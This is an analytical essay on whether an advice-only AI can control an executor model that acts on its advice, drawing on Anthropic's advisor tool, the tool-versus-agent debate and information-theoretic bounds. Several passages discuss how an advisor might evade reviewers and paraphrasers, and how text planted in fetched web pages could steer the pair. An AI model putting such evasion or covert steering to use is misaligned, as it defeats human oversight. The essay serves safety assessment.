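# Whether an AI that only gives advice can control a capable model that acts on it

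## An advisor that only writes and an executor that acts

Some AI systems divide a task between two language models, an advisor and an executor. The advisor only writes text for the executor and calls no tools. The executor reads that text, calls the tools (a web search, a file editor, a command line) and produces the result. The advice channel is everything that passes from advisor to executor, including how often the advisor writes and at what length. Engineers build such pairs mostly to save money, because having a large model write a short plan costs less than having it do the whole job.

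The division also appears to make the system safer, since the stronger model can't act outside the conversation. People disagree about how much this benefit is worth. Short messages can change what a capable model does, so some conclude that a model confined to advice has about as much influence as one that acts. This claim often conflates how much the advice changes outcomes with whether the advisor pursues a goal of its own, though knowing one doesn't establish the other.

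### One call to Anthropic's advisor tool

Anthropic released a product of this kind in April 2026. Its announcement, *The advisor strategy* (2026), describes a setup in which the large Claude model, Opus, is the advisor and the smaller Sonnet or Haiku is the executor. The advisor returns a plan, a correction or a stop signal, and writes nothing that the user sees. The small model runs the task from start to finish and asks for help when it meets a decision it can't resolve. In the more common design, a large model divides the work among smaller ones. The advice evidently helps, since Haiku with an Opus advisor scored more than twice as high as Haiku alone on one web-browsing benchmark.

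*Advisor tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation as of December 2026, describes the mechanics through the example of a developer who asks for a "worker pool" in the programming language Go, a program that shares out jobs and shuts down cleanly. The executor starts on the task and at some point calls a tool named "advisor". The call is empty, and anything the executor put in it would not reach the advisor. So the executor decides when to ask but has no separate way to frame the question.

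Anthropic's server then runs the advisor with standing instructions from Anthropic and gives it the executor's full transcript: the developer's instructions, the tool definitions, all the earlier turns and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in the current turn. The advisor has no tools. It may reason before it answers, but the server passes on only the advice, typically 400 to 700 tokens, or perhaps 300 to 500 words. In the Go example, the advisor recommends a particular way of coordinating the workers and warns that jobs still running at shutdown are the tricky part. The executor then writes the code.

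How much the advice matters depends partly on when the executor asks for it. For coding tasks, Anthropic suggests instructing the executor to call the advisor before it writes anything or commits to an interpretation, and again when it is stuck, is considering a change of approach, or believes it has finished. That comes to two or three calls per task. The first call comes early because, according to Anthropic, the advisor adds most before the executor has settled on an approach. A stricter variant, meant for Haiku on coding work, forbids the first edit or state-changing command until the executor has consulted the advisor, even for one-line changes.

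The advice also stays in the conversation history. The developer sends it back unchanged with each later request, so the executor rereads it for the rest of the job. A second call to the advisor includes the first piece of advice and its results. Anthropic accepts only pairs in which the advisor is at least as capable as the executor. This makes commercial sense, since customers have little reason to pay for worse advice, but it also means that the executor will often be less able than the advisor to find fault with the advice.

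Anthropic's suggested instructions tell the executor to give the advice "serious weight". It should adapt if it follows a step that fails in practice, or if it has primary-source evidence against a specific claim, such as a file or paper that contradicts it. A passing test of its own is not enough reason to depart from the advice, because the test may not check what the advice is about. If data the executor has already retrieved conflict with the advice, it should call the advisor again, explain the conflict and ask which consideration should decide it, rather than silently switch.

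These exceptions all concern matters of fact. They cover an advisor that gets the number of arguments to a function wrong, but they would not catch accurate advice that steers the work towards something nobody asked for, such as a particular supplier, or a design that sends data to an outside service when another design would also work. Against such advice, the executor has little beyond its general training and the developer's other instructions. The tie-break also goes back to the advisor. This arrangement is reasonable engineering if the advisor is the better model and its advice is honest, but it makes deference the default. That default is only suggested, and a developer can write different instructions. Whatever the wording, anyone assessing the pair would need to test how strongly the executor defers.

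### Tools, agents and planning systems

The argument over whether advice is safer than action is older than products like this one, and it was first about AI that advises a human. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the passage.

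Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change some settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. The agent then executes the action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely consequences and some alternatives that also scored well. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out. The tool isn't programmed to maximise anything through its summary, so Karnofsky saw no reason to expect the summary to be deceptive. He distinguished a tool, which has no aims of its own, from an "oracle" in a box, which has aims that its keepers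 restrain.

This picture depends on a user who considers the route and may reject it. If the summary goes instead to a model instructed to take it seriously and then act, the combined system calculates, summarises and executes. The pair does not meet Karnofsky's definition of a tool, though the advisor alone still might.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that goes through every possible action, predicts and scores each outcome, and reports the best action. Yudkowsky objected that no program can go through every possible action on a hard problem, so the resulting plan depends on the search method as well as the scoring. He also argued that reporting is difficult, because the reasons for a chess move may be a search tree of billions of positions, and the reasons for a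 proposed drug may rest on a claim about protein folding that no human can verify.

Designers will therefore require explanations that people understand. To produce them, the program has to model its user, predict how each possible explanation would change the user's beliefs, and choose among the explanations on that basis. Choosing a sentence for its predicted effect on a reader looks much like choosing an action. If the designers score the system on how well things turn out, and not on how accurately the user understands the plan, then a false statement that leads the user to the favoured result scores well. Yudkowsky wrote that "Just make suggestions" was "just more English", and nobody had turned it into a specification.

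He wrote that a sound decision about such systems requires a technical account of exactly what one gains by routing plans through a human, and that he had not got far in making that precise. This gap matters more now than it did then. When an executor model takes the human's place, an assessor needs roughly the account that is missing.

Whether Yudkowsky's description fits an advisor depends on how its makers produced it. It fits the training method in *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) rather closely. There, a small advisor writes candidate advice, a larger model that the researchers leave unchanged produces an output from each piece, and a reward computed from that output updates the advisor. The advice is vague at first and becomes clear and actionable with training. The training favours advice for what it gets the larger model to do, even though nobody writes a program to predict how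 that model will respond. It is less clear whether the description fits an advisor that a company merely prompts to be helpful.

Karnofsky later put less weight on the distinction between tools and agents. He announced the change in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky 2016) and gave his reasons in a longer document, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had not seen AI researchers use the tool-agent argument, which made him doubt its importance. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, also seemed to make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and modern methods made it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers. He still allowed that tools might have potential, but he thought the approach was more likely to prove infeasible than he had before. The transparency problem also applies with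 some force to advisors. The tool he described in 2012 would show its user the options and their scores, whereas an advisor built on a language model returns a few paragraphs of prose and does not show any scoring behind them.

The argument appears most recently, and more briefly, in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind. The report accepts that high capability can in theory exist without agency, and mentions proposals to separate the two, such as "Scientist AI". But it says that a question-answering model which interacts with a persistent world is still an agent. Its actions are texts, and it differs from other agents in its "reduced controllability and action-bandwidth". According to the report, even if such a model aims only to minimise its future prediction errors, it has an implicit incentive to make the world more predictable and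 to manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers.

"Agent" has a slightly different meaning here than it did in 2012. Genewein and colleagues base their claim on a structure in which a system's outputs change the world that its later inputs come from. Anthropic's advisor tool has that structure within a single task whenever the executor calls it twice. For assessing an advisor and executor together, it is more useful to define an agent more narrowly, as a system that selects its outputs for their expected effects on the world. The advisor tool could have the structure, which makes such selection possible, without selecting its outputs this way.

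*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) defines an oracle as agentic if it has either of two capabilities. The first is access to an environment that it can inspect and change. The second is goal-directed control, which means breaking up a goal, posing its own intermediate questions, evaluating partial results, revising the plan and deciding when to stop. An advisor is built without access to the environment, but it might well have some of the goal-directed control inside its reasoning, and taking away its tools does not test for that.

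### Five terms

Stating the claim about advisors precisely requires a few terms from information theory and a couple specific to the problem. Two of these terms involve a comparison with baseline messages, which are either advice from a source with no aim, such as random text, or advice from a model the assessor already trusts.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bit | The information in one choice between two equally likely alternatives; b bits distinguish 2^b alternatives | Picking one of eight files takes 3 bits |
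| Leverage | How much the choice of advice changes the probabilities of outcomes, whatever the advisor's motives | After one message the executor deletes an old database in 5% of runs, after another in 85% |
| Control | Leverage that reliably brings about whichever outcome someone has set the advisor to produce, including outcomes the executor would not have chosen | Whichever of four designs is the target, the executor builds that one in 95 runs out of 100 |
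| Surprisal | The number of bits log2(1/q) for a message that the baseline source would send with probability q | A message that a trusted model would send once in 1,024 calls has a surprisal of 10 bits |
| Mutual information | The number of bits that knowing one variable tells us, on average, about another | If the advice is A or B equally often and the executor always obeys, the advice carries 1 bit about the outcome; if the executor ignores it, 0 bits |

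These quantities are easy to confuse, but they measure different things. In the last example, an executor that obeys nine times out of ten reduces the mutual information to about 0.53 bits, which sounds like a large loss for an advisor that still usually gets its way. If the advisor always sends the message that usually leads the executor to delete the database, the mutual information between advice and outcome across its calls is zero, because the advice never varies. Yet deletion is 80 percentage points likelier than it would be with the other message. Surprisal can also understate the advisor's influence, because "Clean up the old tables" is an ordinary thing for a trusted model to write but can do a lot of damage at the wrong time.

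None of the measures in bits depends on the stakes of a decision. Choosing whether to keep or delete a company's backups takes one bit, the same as choosing between two variable names.

### The argument from few bits

With these terms the case for worrying about advisors has four lines.

1. A few bits are enough to redirect a capable model.
2. The advisor chooses those bits.
3. The executor can do much in the world.
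4. So the advisor has an agent's leverage.

The property in premise 1 is low-bit steerability, which means that a message of a few bits is enough to change a model's behaviour substantially. This is plausible because the message doesn't have to contain the behaviour. The executor can already write a worker pool in five different ways, and the advice only has to pick one. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) makes the bits easy to count, because its advisor draws its advice from a fixed list of directives for an executor whose weights never change. In one of its four settings, a shopping task, the list has 6 directives, so naming one takes about 2.6 bits. In another, on finance, the list has 103, so naming one takes about 6.7 bits. If the advisor could choose any combination of directives, the maximum would be 6 bits for shopping and 103 bits for finance. Five hundred tokens of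 free text can carry far more.

Anthropic reports a small piece of evidence for premise 1. Some executors don't consult the advisor early on, so Anthropic tried adding a two-sentence reminder before their second turn. The executor then called the advisor immediately in 74% of attempts with Sonnet and 98% with Haiku 4.5. That is a strong response to very little text, but the case was about as easy as possible, since the reminder came as a message from the user and asked for something the executor already had instructions to do. Measuring the reminder's leverage would also require knowing how often executors call the advisor at the same turn without it. Premise 1 needs to hold for the outcome of the work, not just for a step in it, and the reminder changed outcomes less than behaviour. It raised the share of tasks that Haiku completed by roughly 7 percentage points and had no measurable effect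 on Sonnet's.

Premise 2 depends on what "chooses" means. In a weak sense, the advisor chooses the bits if they originate with it. A coin would also choose them in this sense if the executor were instructed to obey it. In a stronger sense, choosing means picking the message because of what will follow from it. The weak sense is enough for leverage, but control takes more because the advisor must send different messages for different targets and get each one right.

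An assessor can check premise 3 more directly than the other premises, by reading the list of the executor's tools and permissions. These vary widely. In one example in Anthropic's documentation, the executor has web search and a command line alongside the advisor, and what a command line can do depends on the machine it runs on. Another executor might only be able to draft replies for a person to send.

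Even if all three premises are true, line 4 doesn't follow, because the advisor's messages may redirect the executor without affecting the outcomes that matter. An advisor may have nearly as much influence as an agent over a program's architecture, even if no message of any length would get the executor to wipe a server. It is therefore more accurate to state the conclusion separately for each action the executor could take, in terms of how much the choice of advice changes its probability.

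An advisor can have a lot of leverage without being an agent, as the coin shows, although some people conclude otherwise. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives a less artificial example. Route planners like Google Maps and Waze only list routes, but countless drivers follow them and become "appendages" of the software. This shifts traffic across whole neighbourhoods, sometimes for the worse, because the fastest route for one driver can slow everybody down when everyone takes it. Gwern uses the example to argue that no clean boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, but it also shows large leverage in a system that, on Karnofsky's description at least, has no aims. Conversely, an advisor might plan many moves ahead in pursuit of an aim and have no leverage because its executor ignores it.

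Two advisors with the same measured leverage still need different precautions if only one of them is an agent, because agency affects what the leverage will do. A route planner can push traffic in one direction for years without anyone having intended it, and the remedy is to notice the pattern and fix the scoring. An advisor that selects its messages for their effects may change its wording when a reviewer starts blocking the old wording.

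### Which premise each reply attacks

People who give the usual replies to the argument don't all deny the same thing, and they often give one reply where another is needed.

Reading the advice weakens premise 2, because a person or model that can block messages before they reach the executor limits which ones the advisor can use. The advisor can still choose among the messages that pass, and if premise 1 is right, the differences between several innocent-looking messages may be enough to control the executor. The check also requires advice that someone can read, and some of Anthropic's newer advisor models return theirs to the developer encrypted.

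Rewording the advice also weakens premise 2, but only partly. A paraphraser, a separate model that restates the advice before the executor reads it, removes any influence that depends on the exact wording but is meant to preserve the meaning. If the problem with "clean up the old tables" is its meaning, a faithful paraphrase will preserve the problem. Shortening the advice, which Anthropic lets users do with a hard cap or a request for brevity, gives the advisor fewer bits with which to influence the executor. Premise 1 severely limits how much this helps, because if six or seven bits are enough to redirect the executor, an 80-word limit still leaves plenty of room.

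Another reply is that the advisor is limited in what it can optimise. It may be unable to predict what the executor will do with a given sentence, or its training may never have rewarded it for the sentence's effects. Someone who gives this reply denies premise 2 in the strong sense, and so also denies that the advisor has control or is an agent. Premise 2 in the weak sense is unaffected, because an advisor that cannot predict what its words will cause may still cause a great deal. The reply therefore does not address the worry about leverage.

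Developers can also weaken premises 1 and 3 by changing the executor. Narrowing its permissions weakens premise 3. Training or instructing it to weigh advice sceptically weakens premise 1, while instructing it to give the advice serious weight strengthens that premise. But a sceptical executor will probably discount some good advice along with the bad, which defeats part of the purpose of having an advisor.

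### What an assessor must find out about a given pair

Premises 1 and 3 vary so much from one pair of advisor and executor to the next that a general judgement about advisors is of little use. Anyone assessing a particular pair needs to establish the following.

- What can the executor do without anyone's approval, and which of those actions are hard to reverse?
- When does the executor ask for advice? A call before the first edit can shape the whole approach. A call after the work is done can mostly send it back for changes.
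- What instructions does the executor have for weighing advice, and does it follow them? The second half needs runs in which the advice is wrong, or right but unwanted.
- How do the probabilities of the outcomes that matter differ between the advisor's messages and baseline messages? A rise in the average score won't answer this, because an advisor can raise the score and shift some other outcome at the same time.
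- Who else can write to the advisor? In Anthropic's tool it reads the whole transcript, including tool results, and Anthropic found that it follows instructions addressed to it directly much more reliably than descriptions in the third person. A web page that the executor has fetched is also part of that transcript. Whether a stranger's text placed there can steer the advisor, and through it the executor, is worth testing.
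- Who can read the advice before the executor acts on it, and does anything reword or shorten it on the way?
- What did the advisor's training reward? Rewards for advice that human readers judged sensible give weaker grounds for suspecting that the advisor selects messages for their effects than rewards computed from what an executor went on to do.
- Does the advisor receive the results of its earlier advice, within a task or across tasks? Without them it has to rely on what it already knows about executors of that kind, which for a model from the same family may be quite a lot.

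## How few bits it takes to specify a behaviour

Premise 1, that a few bits are enough to redirect a capable model, is a claim about how briefly someone can describe a behaviour to the executor. The standard measure of how briefly a string x can be described is its Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, whereas a record of a million coin flips almost certainly needs a program about as long as the record. The conditional form, K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it can also read y. For example, a program that prints the French translation of a novel can be shorter if it can read the English original.

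For an advisor, the relevant quantity is K(behaviour | executor), the length of the shortest message that makes the executor produce the behaviour, given what it already knows and has read for the task. The executor stands in for the computer and the message for the program. An assessor also has to decide how often the behaviour must occur, for example in nine runs out of ten, and how exact it must be. When the executor is writing code, many different programs will pass a given set of tests, so asking for any one of them takes fewer bits than asking for a particular one.

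Nobody can compute, in practice, the length of the shortest message that produces a given behaviour. Trying every message in order of length would find it, but with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, as in Meta's Llama 3 models, there are about 10^51 messages of ten tokens. An assessor can still get an upper bound from any message that works, since the shortest one is no longer than that.

### "Use the French tax rules"

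Suppose an executor is preparing a company's tax estimate and the advisor writes "use the French tax rules". If the executor would otherwise have been equally likely to pick any of 200 countries, the message supplies log2(200), or about 7.6 bits. If the files contain a Paris address, so that the executor would have used the French rules nine times out of ten anyway, the message supplies about 0.15 bits.

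The advisor would have to send the rules themselves to an executor that had never seen French tax law. If they run to 300,000 words, that is 1.5 million bits even at five bits a word. A short message works only because training has already put those rules into the executor's weights, and it fails when the executor lacks the relevant knowledge. If the government changed a rate after the executor's training ended, the same message would produce the old rate, and the advisor would have to spell out the new one.

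K(behaviour | executor) measures how many bits it takes to get the executor to carry out a behaviour, which can be many more than it takes to name it. "Delete the backups" names a behaviour in three words, but an executor trained to refuse might need a page of false justification before it complied. It might also refuse whatever anyone wrote, in which case K is infinite by convention. Premise 1 can therefore be false of producing a behaviour even when it is true of naming it.

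The number of bits in the message itself is a separate measure. A token from Llama 3's vocabulary carries at most log2(128,256) bits, or about 17. "Use the French tax rules" is around five tokens, so it uses up to 85 bits of text to specify a 7.6-bit choice. With a vocabulary of that size, a 500-token piece of advice, roughly what Anthropic's advisor tool returns, carries at most about 8,500 bits.

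### Counting trained parameters

The earliest measurements of this kind involved training, with no messages at all. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) describes a way to count how many numbers a task really requires. A neural network has D weights, and training normally adjusts all of them. In these experiments, the trainer adjusted only d numbers, and a fixed random rule turned them into changes to every weight:

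θ = θ₀ + Pφ

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, φ is the d trained numbers and P is the random rule. The experimenters raised d until good solutions first appeared and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension of the problem. They measured it on image-recognition and reinforcement-learning tasks.

*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) gives a geometric definition that helps explain why d can be small. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. If there are p weights and the settings that work form a set of dimension p − k, the intrinsic dimension is k. A low k means the task imposes few conditions on the weights, so even a small random slice through the space of possible weights is likely to contain a solution. Converting dimensions to bits requires an assumption about precision, because a single real number can hold any amount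 of information.

*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to language models already trained on large amounts of text. One of the tasks, MRPC, asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and has about 3,700 training examples. With RoBERTa-Large, training 207 numbers was enough to reach 90% of the score from adjusting all the weights. A similar task with pairs of questions took 774 numbers. At 32 bits each, 207 numbers take up 6,624 bits, less than a kilobyte.

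Aghajanyan and colleagues interpret the count as the length of the shortest description of the task, given the pre-trained model. This is close to K(behaviour | executor), with trained numbers in place of a message. Two of their findings support premise 1. First, larger models generally needed fewer numbers. Second, when they retrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured the count every 10,000 updates, it fell for each task as general training went on, even though that training never included the tasks.

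The 90% target is easier to reach than it sounds, because it means 90% of the score after full training rather than 90% of the improvement. If full training gives 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. On a two-way question where guessing gets 50%, reaching that target takes about three-quarters of the improvement from full training.

The counts have since fallen much further. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on school maths problems. They changed each weight matrix W by the rule

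W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V describe the main directions in which W already acts, the P's are fixed random matrices and only the v's are trained. By using the same v's throughout the network they got down to 13 trained numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 208 bits. They trained by reinforcement learning, with several attempts at each problem and a reward for a correct final answer.

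The headline result is 91% on the school maths test. It is less clear how much the 208 bits contributed, because the paper's text puts the untrained model's score at 76% and its table of results puts it at 88.2%. The table's average over six maths benchmarks is a better comparison. The untrained model scores 40.3, the model with 13 trained numbers (208 bits) scores 50.1, and the model with all 7.6 billion weights trained scores 55.2. The 208 bits therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement that came from training every weight.

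Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only its style had to change, perhaps towards longer answers. If so, the 13 numbers select something the model already has, as the instruction "use the French tax rules" does. Other results in the paper fit this explanation. When the researchers trained on worked solutions instead of rewards, 13 numbers reached only 83%. They hypothesise that a worked solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the answer right, and that this kind of training pushes the model to store them all. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, and the researchers mention that Qwen may have met similar problems in its earlier training. They tested only mathematics, so other skills may need more trained numbers.

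The 208 bits also leave out the scheme that turns 13 numbers into billions of weight changes. Theorists usually ignore such fixed overhead, but it matters when the total is this small. More importantly, an advisor cannot change the executor's weights. A 208-bit message would be about 12 tokens long, roughly the length of "work through the problem at length and check each step", but it doesn't follow that any sentence has the same effect as the 13 numbers.

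### Vectors that an advisor cannot write

Prompt tuning, which Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant introduced in 2021, trains numbers in the input instead of the model's weights. A language model converts each token it reads into a vector, a long list of numbers. In prompt tuning, the trainer puts a few extra vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of the user's text and adjusts them until the model does the task well. According to the summary of this work in *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026), soft prompts catch up with training the full model as models get larger.

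The success of soft prompts is weak evidence for premise 1, because it shows little about what 100 tokens of text can do. A soft prompt of 100 vectors takes up the same room as 100 tokens of advice, but with 4,096 dimensions at 16 bits each, it comes to about 6.6 million bits, whereas 100 tokens of text hold at most 1,700. Each text token selects one of the vectors in the model's vocabulary, while a trained vector can lie anywhere between them.

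The 6.6 million figure also overstates what the vectors contribute. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained single vectors that each made an unmodified Llama-3.1-8B reproduce a chosen passage of up to 1,568 tokens from an old book. Such a vector has room for 65,536 bits, but it reduced the model's uncertainty about the text by only about 4,866 bits, or 7% of its capacity. The rest of the information needed to reproduce the text came from the model's own ability to predict English.

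For sequences of random words the limit fell to 792 tokens, although the number of bits was nearly the same, at 4,541. So each model can store a roughly fixed number of bits per vector, and a text fits if its total surprisal to the model is below that number. Unfamiliar text has more surprisal per token, so fewer tokens fit. Similarly, an adviser can convey a familiar plan in a few words but has to spell out every detail of an arbitrary one.

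This work also gives a more realistic estimate of the information in a written message. In one set of trials by Tarasov and colleagues, the passages averaged 1,438 tokens and about 4,400 bits, or about 3 bits a token. At that rate, 500 tokens of ordinary prose hold about 1,500 bits rather than 8,500. Advice about a transcript the reader can also see probably holds even fewer bits, because it is more predictable.

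Tarasov and colleagues found a problem with using these vectors to direct a model. Kuratov and colleagues had measured accuracy by showing the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, but when the model continues from its own output, an early mistake ruins everything after it. Vectors that scored about 99% with the correct preceding tokens reproduced less than 1% of the text in free generation, because the few errors fell almost entirely on the first two tokens. Tarasov and colleagues fixed this by lengthening the target one token at a time and requiring perfect reproduction at every stage.

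The second problem remained after the fix. A model with one of these vectors in front of its input did somewhat worse on multiple-choice questions, even when it could also read the original passage, and it failed almost completely when it had to generate its answers. Tarasov and colleagues call this "brittle steering". To get a database redesigned, an advisor needs the executor to change direction while keeping its skills, and forcing a model to produce an exact text is no evidence that an advisor can achieve this.

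The effect also doesn't depend on the model generating the text word by word. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) shows that an unmodified model can produce many accurate tokens in a single pass from learned vectors. But those vectors are also trained against a known text, and nobody can write them out as a sentence.

The method in *Memory Tokens* (2025) adds a new token to a model's vocabulary and trains only that token's vector until the model regenerates a chosen text from it. A message of one token (17 bits) then produces the whole text. The bits that specify the text are now stored in the executor's vocabulary, and each new text needs its own token and training. A list that both models share also allows shorter messages. An advisor in *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* can name one of 103 directives in 6.7 bits because somebody wrote them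 beforehand. When a very short message has a large effect on an executor, an assessor should look for what someone stored in the executor earlier.

### Prompts made of real tokens

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, used inputs that an advisor could at least type. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia text, chose a target for the next token, and searched for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, made the target the model's first choice. They used three models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The result depends heavily on how they chose the target:

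- When the target was the word that really came next, they found a prompt at least 97% of the time.
- When it was one of the 75 tokens the model already considered most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time.
- When they drew the target evenly from the whole ranking, from the likeliest token to the least likely, they succeeded 46% of the time with Falcon-7b.

People tend to quote the first figure, but language models often predict the real next word without help. The third figure comes closest to measuring control, because the target is unrelated to what the model would have predicted, and there the search failed more often than it succeeded. When the search did succeed, though, an unlikely target didn't need a longer prompt than a likely one, and some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer.

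Measured in bits, this is inefficient. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so each token carries 16 bits. The experimenters used a ten-token prompt, or up to 160 bits, to force a single 16-bit choice. A user of a modern chat model could probably use fewer bits by writing "reply with the word" followed by the word itself. The count depends as much on the awkward task, in which an unrelated passage followed the prompt, as on how easily models change course.

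A failed search doesn't prove that a target is out of reach. *When control meets large language models* (2026) notes, in restating the framework, that the prompts a search finds give only a lower bound on what is reachable. Bhargava and colleagues also proved a condition under which a target is out of reach for a single self-attention layer, the component through which tokens influence one another. The existing text pulls the layer's output in some direction. If the part of that pull that points away from the target exceeds kγ, no prompt of k tokens can reach the target, where γ depends on the existing text, the layer's weights and the maximum size of the token vectors. Each extra prompt token can therefore offset only a limited amount of the pull. The theorem does not cover a whole model, but it suggests why a short message might do less in a long transcript than in an empty one.

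Advisors ask for what they want in plain language, which none of the work above involves. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) asked three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories with a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, they told the model the level requested and the level it had produced. They called a model controllable if it could reach every level, to within 0.1, from at least nine in ten conversation openings. None of the three managed this within five turns without examples, but two did when given five examples.

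Specifying one of ten levels of formality takes about 3.3 bits, but a message containing those bits was not enough to make the models produce the requested level. The researchers had checked that some input could produce each requested level, so the models were capable of it and the requests failed to elicit it. Asking for a string of one to ten words or characters is also a choice among ten, yet Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, matched the requested length very well and the requested formality poorly. The number of bits in an instruction therefore does not by itself predict whether the executor can follow it. Larger models did better at formality, but even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen missed the requested level by 0.25 on average, when random levels would miss by 0.33.

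The following table puts the main results on one scale, using 17 bits a token except for Falcon.

| Result | What the experimenters chose | Bits | Same size in text tokens | Could an advisor send it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, maths | 13 numbers at 16 bits | 208 | 12 | No, it changes the weights |
| Aghajanyan and colleagues, MRPC | 207 numbers at 32 bits | 6,624 | 390 | No, it changes the weights |
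| A 100-vector soft prompt | 409,600 numbers at 16 bits | 6.6 million | 390,000 | No, it isn't text |
| Kuratov and colleagues, one vector | 4,096 numbers at 16 bits | 65,536, of which about 4,866 had an effect | 3,900, or 290 | No, it isn't text |
| Bhargava and colleagues, one forced token | Up to 10 Falcon tokens | 160 | 10 | Yes, if it could find the prompt |

The maths result shows that 208 bits can separate a model's ordinary behaviour from a much better one. But those bits changed the model's weights, which an advisor cannot do, and the prompt experiments show that writing the right text is harder than such a small figure implies.

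### Whether an advisor can find the message

Finding each of the short descriptions above took a long search. Bhargava and colleagues used an algorithm that proposes changes to the prompt using the model's internal gradients and then tests them. Morris and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the set. If marking an attempt right or wrong gives at most one bit, up to 90,000 bits of reward went into choosing 208 bits. Kuratov and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 rounds of adjustment for each text, which took 10 to 20 minutes on a data-centre processor for the larger models.

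*GradMem* (2026) gives some idea of how much text a short search can fit into a memory vector. It trains a model in advance to write each text into memory vectors with only one or two rounds of adjustment. With Llama-3.2-3B, one vector held 32 tokens at 99% accuracy. Kuratov and colleagues had fitted 1,024 tokens into one vector for the same model, so vectors that hold more text exist, but the quick method doesn't find them.

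An ordinary advisor can't use the executor's gradients or make thousands of attempts. It writes one or a few messages per task, using what it already knows about models like the executor, although a trained advisor can do much of the searching for effective messages beforehand. Bhargava and colleagues list as an open question how well language models can learn to control each other.

The difficulty of finding a prompt limits advisors much less when the behaviour has a common name. An advisor can write "use the French tax rules" or "store the data with this supplier" without searching. The long searches were for targets such as an arbitrary next token or an exact passage, which nobody would normally want from an executor. Developers can therefore take some comfort from how hard strange prompts are to find, but not where a plain request would produce the behaviour.

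### Long tasks and unfamiliar behaviours

Forcing a token takes one step, but a coding job may take hundreds. Some advice needs to work only once. For example, if the executor adopts a database design at the start, its later work will tend to follow from that choice. Other outcomes require the executor to make the same unusual decision repeatedly, while test results, error messages and the user's instructions push it back towards its usual behaviour. The experiments above cover single tokens, passages of text, maths problems and short dialogues, so they don't show how many bits it takes to keep an executor on an unusual course through a long task with tools. They also use models of at most 40 billion parameters. The trend with size suggests that current executors need fewer bits, but that is an extrapolation.

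A message can have a large effect on an executor without its sender being able to choose that effect. In the reproduction experiments, a wrong token in the first two positions sent the entire passage off course, but not towards any particular output. An advisor that can only disrupt the output in this way influences the task but does not control it.

Behaviours that are unfamiliar to the executor need long descriptions, whoever writes them. A company's private file format or a newly invented accounting method has no short name that the executor will understand. There are far fewer short messages than conceivable behaviours, so most behaviours can't have short names. But the behaviours an assessor worries about are usually familiar. A capable executor already knows how to delete a database, upload a file or recommend a supplier, so a short description is enough, and the doubt is whether the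 executor will comply.

Tools also weaken the protection that unfamiliarity gives. If the executor can search the web or open files, the advisor can send an address instead of a description, and the executor will fetch the remaining thousands of bits itself. An assessor should therefore count everything the executor can reach as part of its context when estimating K(behaviour | executor). In practice, the assessor can write the plainest instruction for each worrying behaviour, measure how often the executor carries it out in the middle of a realistic task, and shorten the instruction until it stops working. The length of the shortest version that works is an upper bound on what an advisor would need. Even if every version fails, a model that knows the executor better may still find a message that works.

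## What a message of a given length can achieve at most

Testing shorter and shorter instructions shows how little text is enough to change what an executor does, but not what the best possible message could achieve. Information theory limits what any message of a given length can achieve, including messages that no search would find. The limits apply to the probability of an outcome, the number of different goals an advisor can serve, and how much the advisor gains from knowing the situation. They follow from elementary facts about probability, so they hold however clever the advisor is.

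### How far a message can raise a probability

Suppose an advisor can send any of the 2^b messages that are b bits long. A tester first puts a random source in the advisor's place, which sends each message equally often, and finds that some outcome B, such as deletion of the backups, happens with probability p. That probability is the average over all the messages:

p = [P(B | m₁) + P(B | m₂) + …] / 2^b

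No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can be larger than the whole sum. For the best message, therefore,

P(B | best message) ≤ 2^b × p

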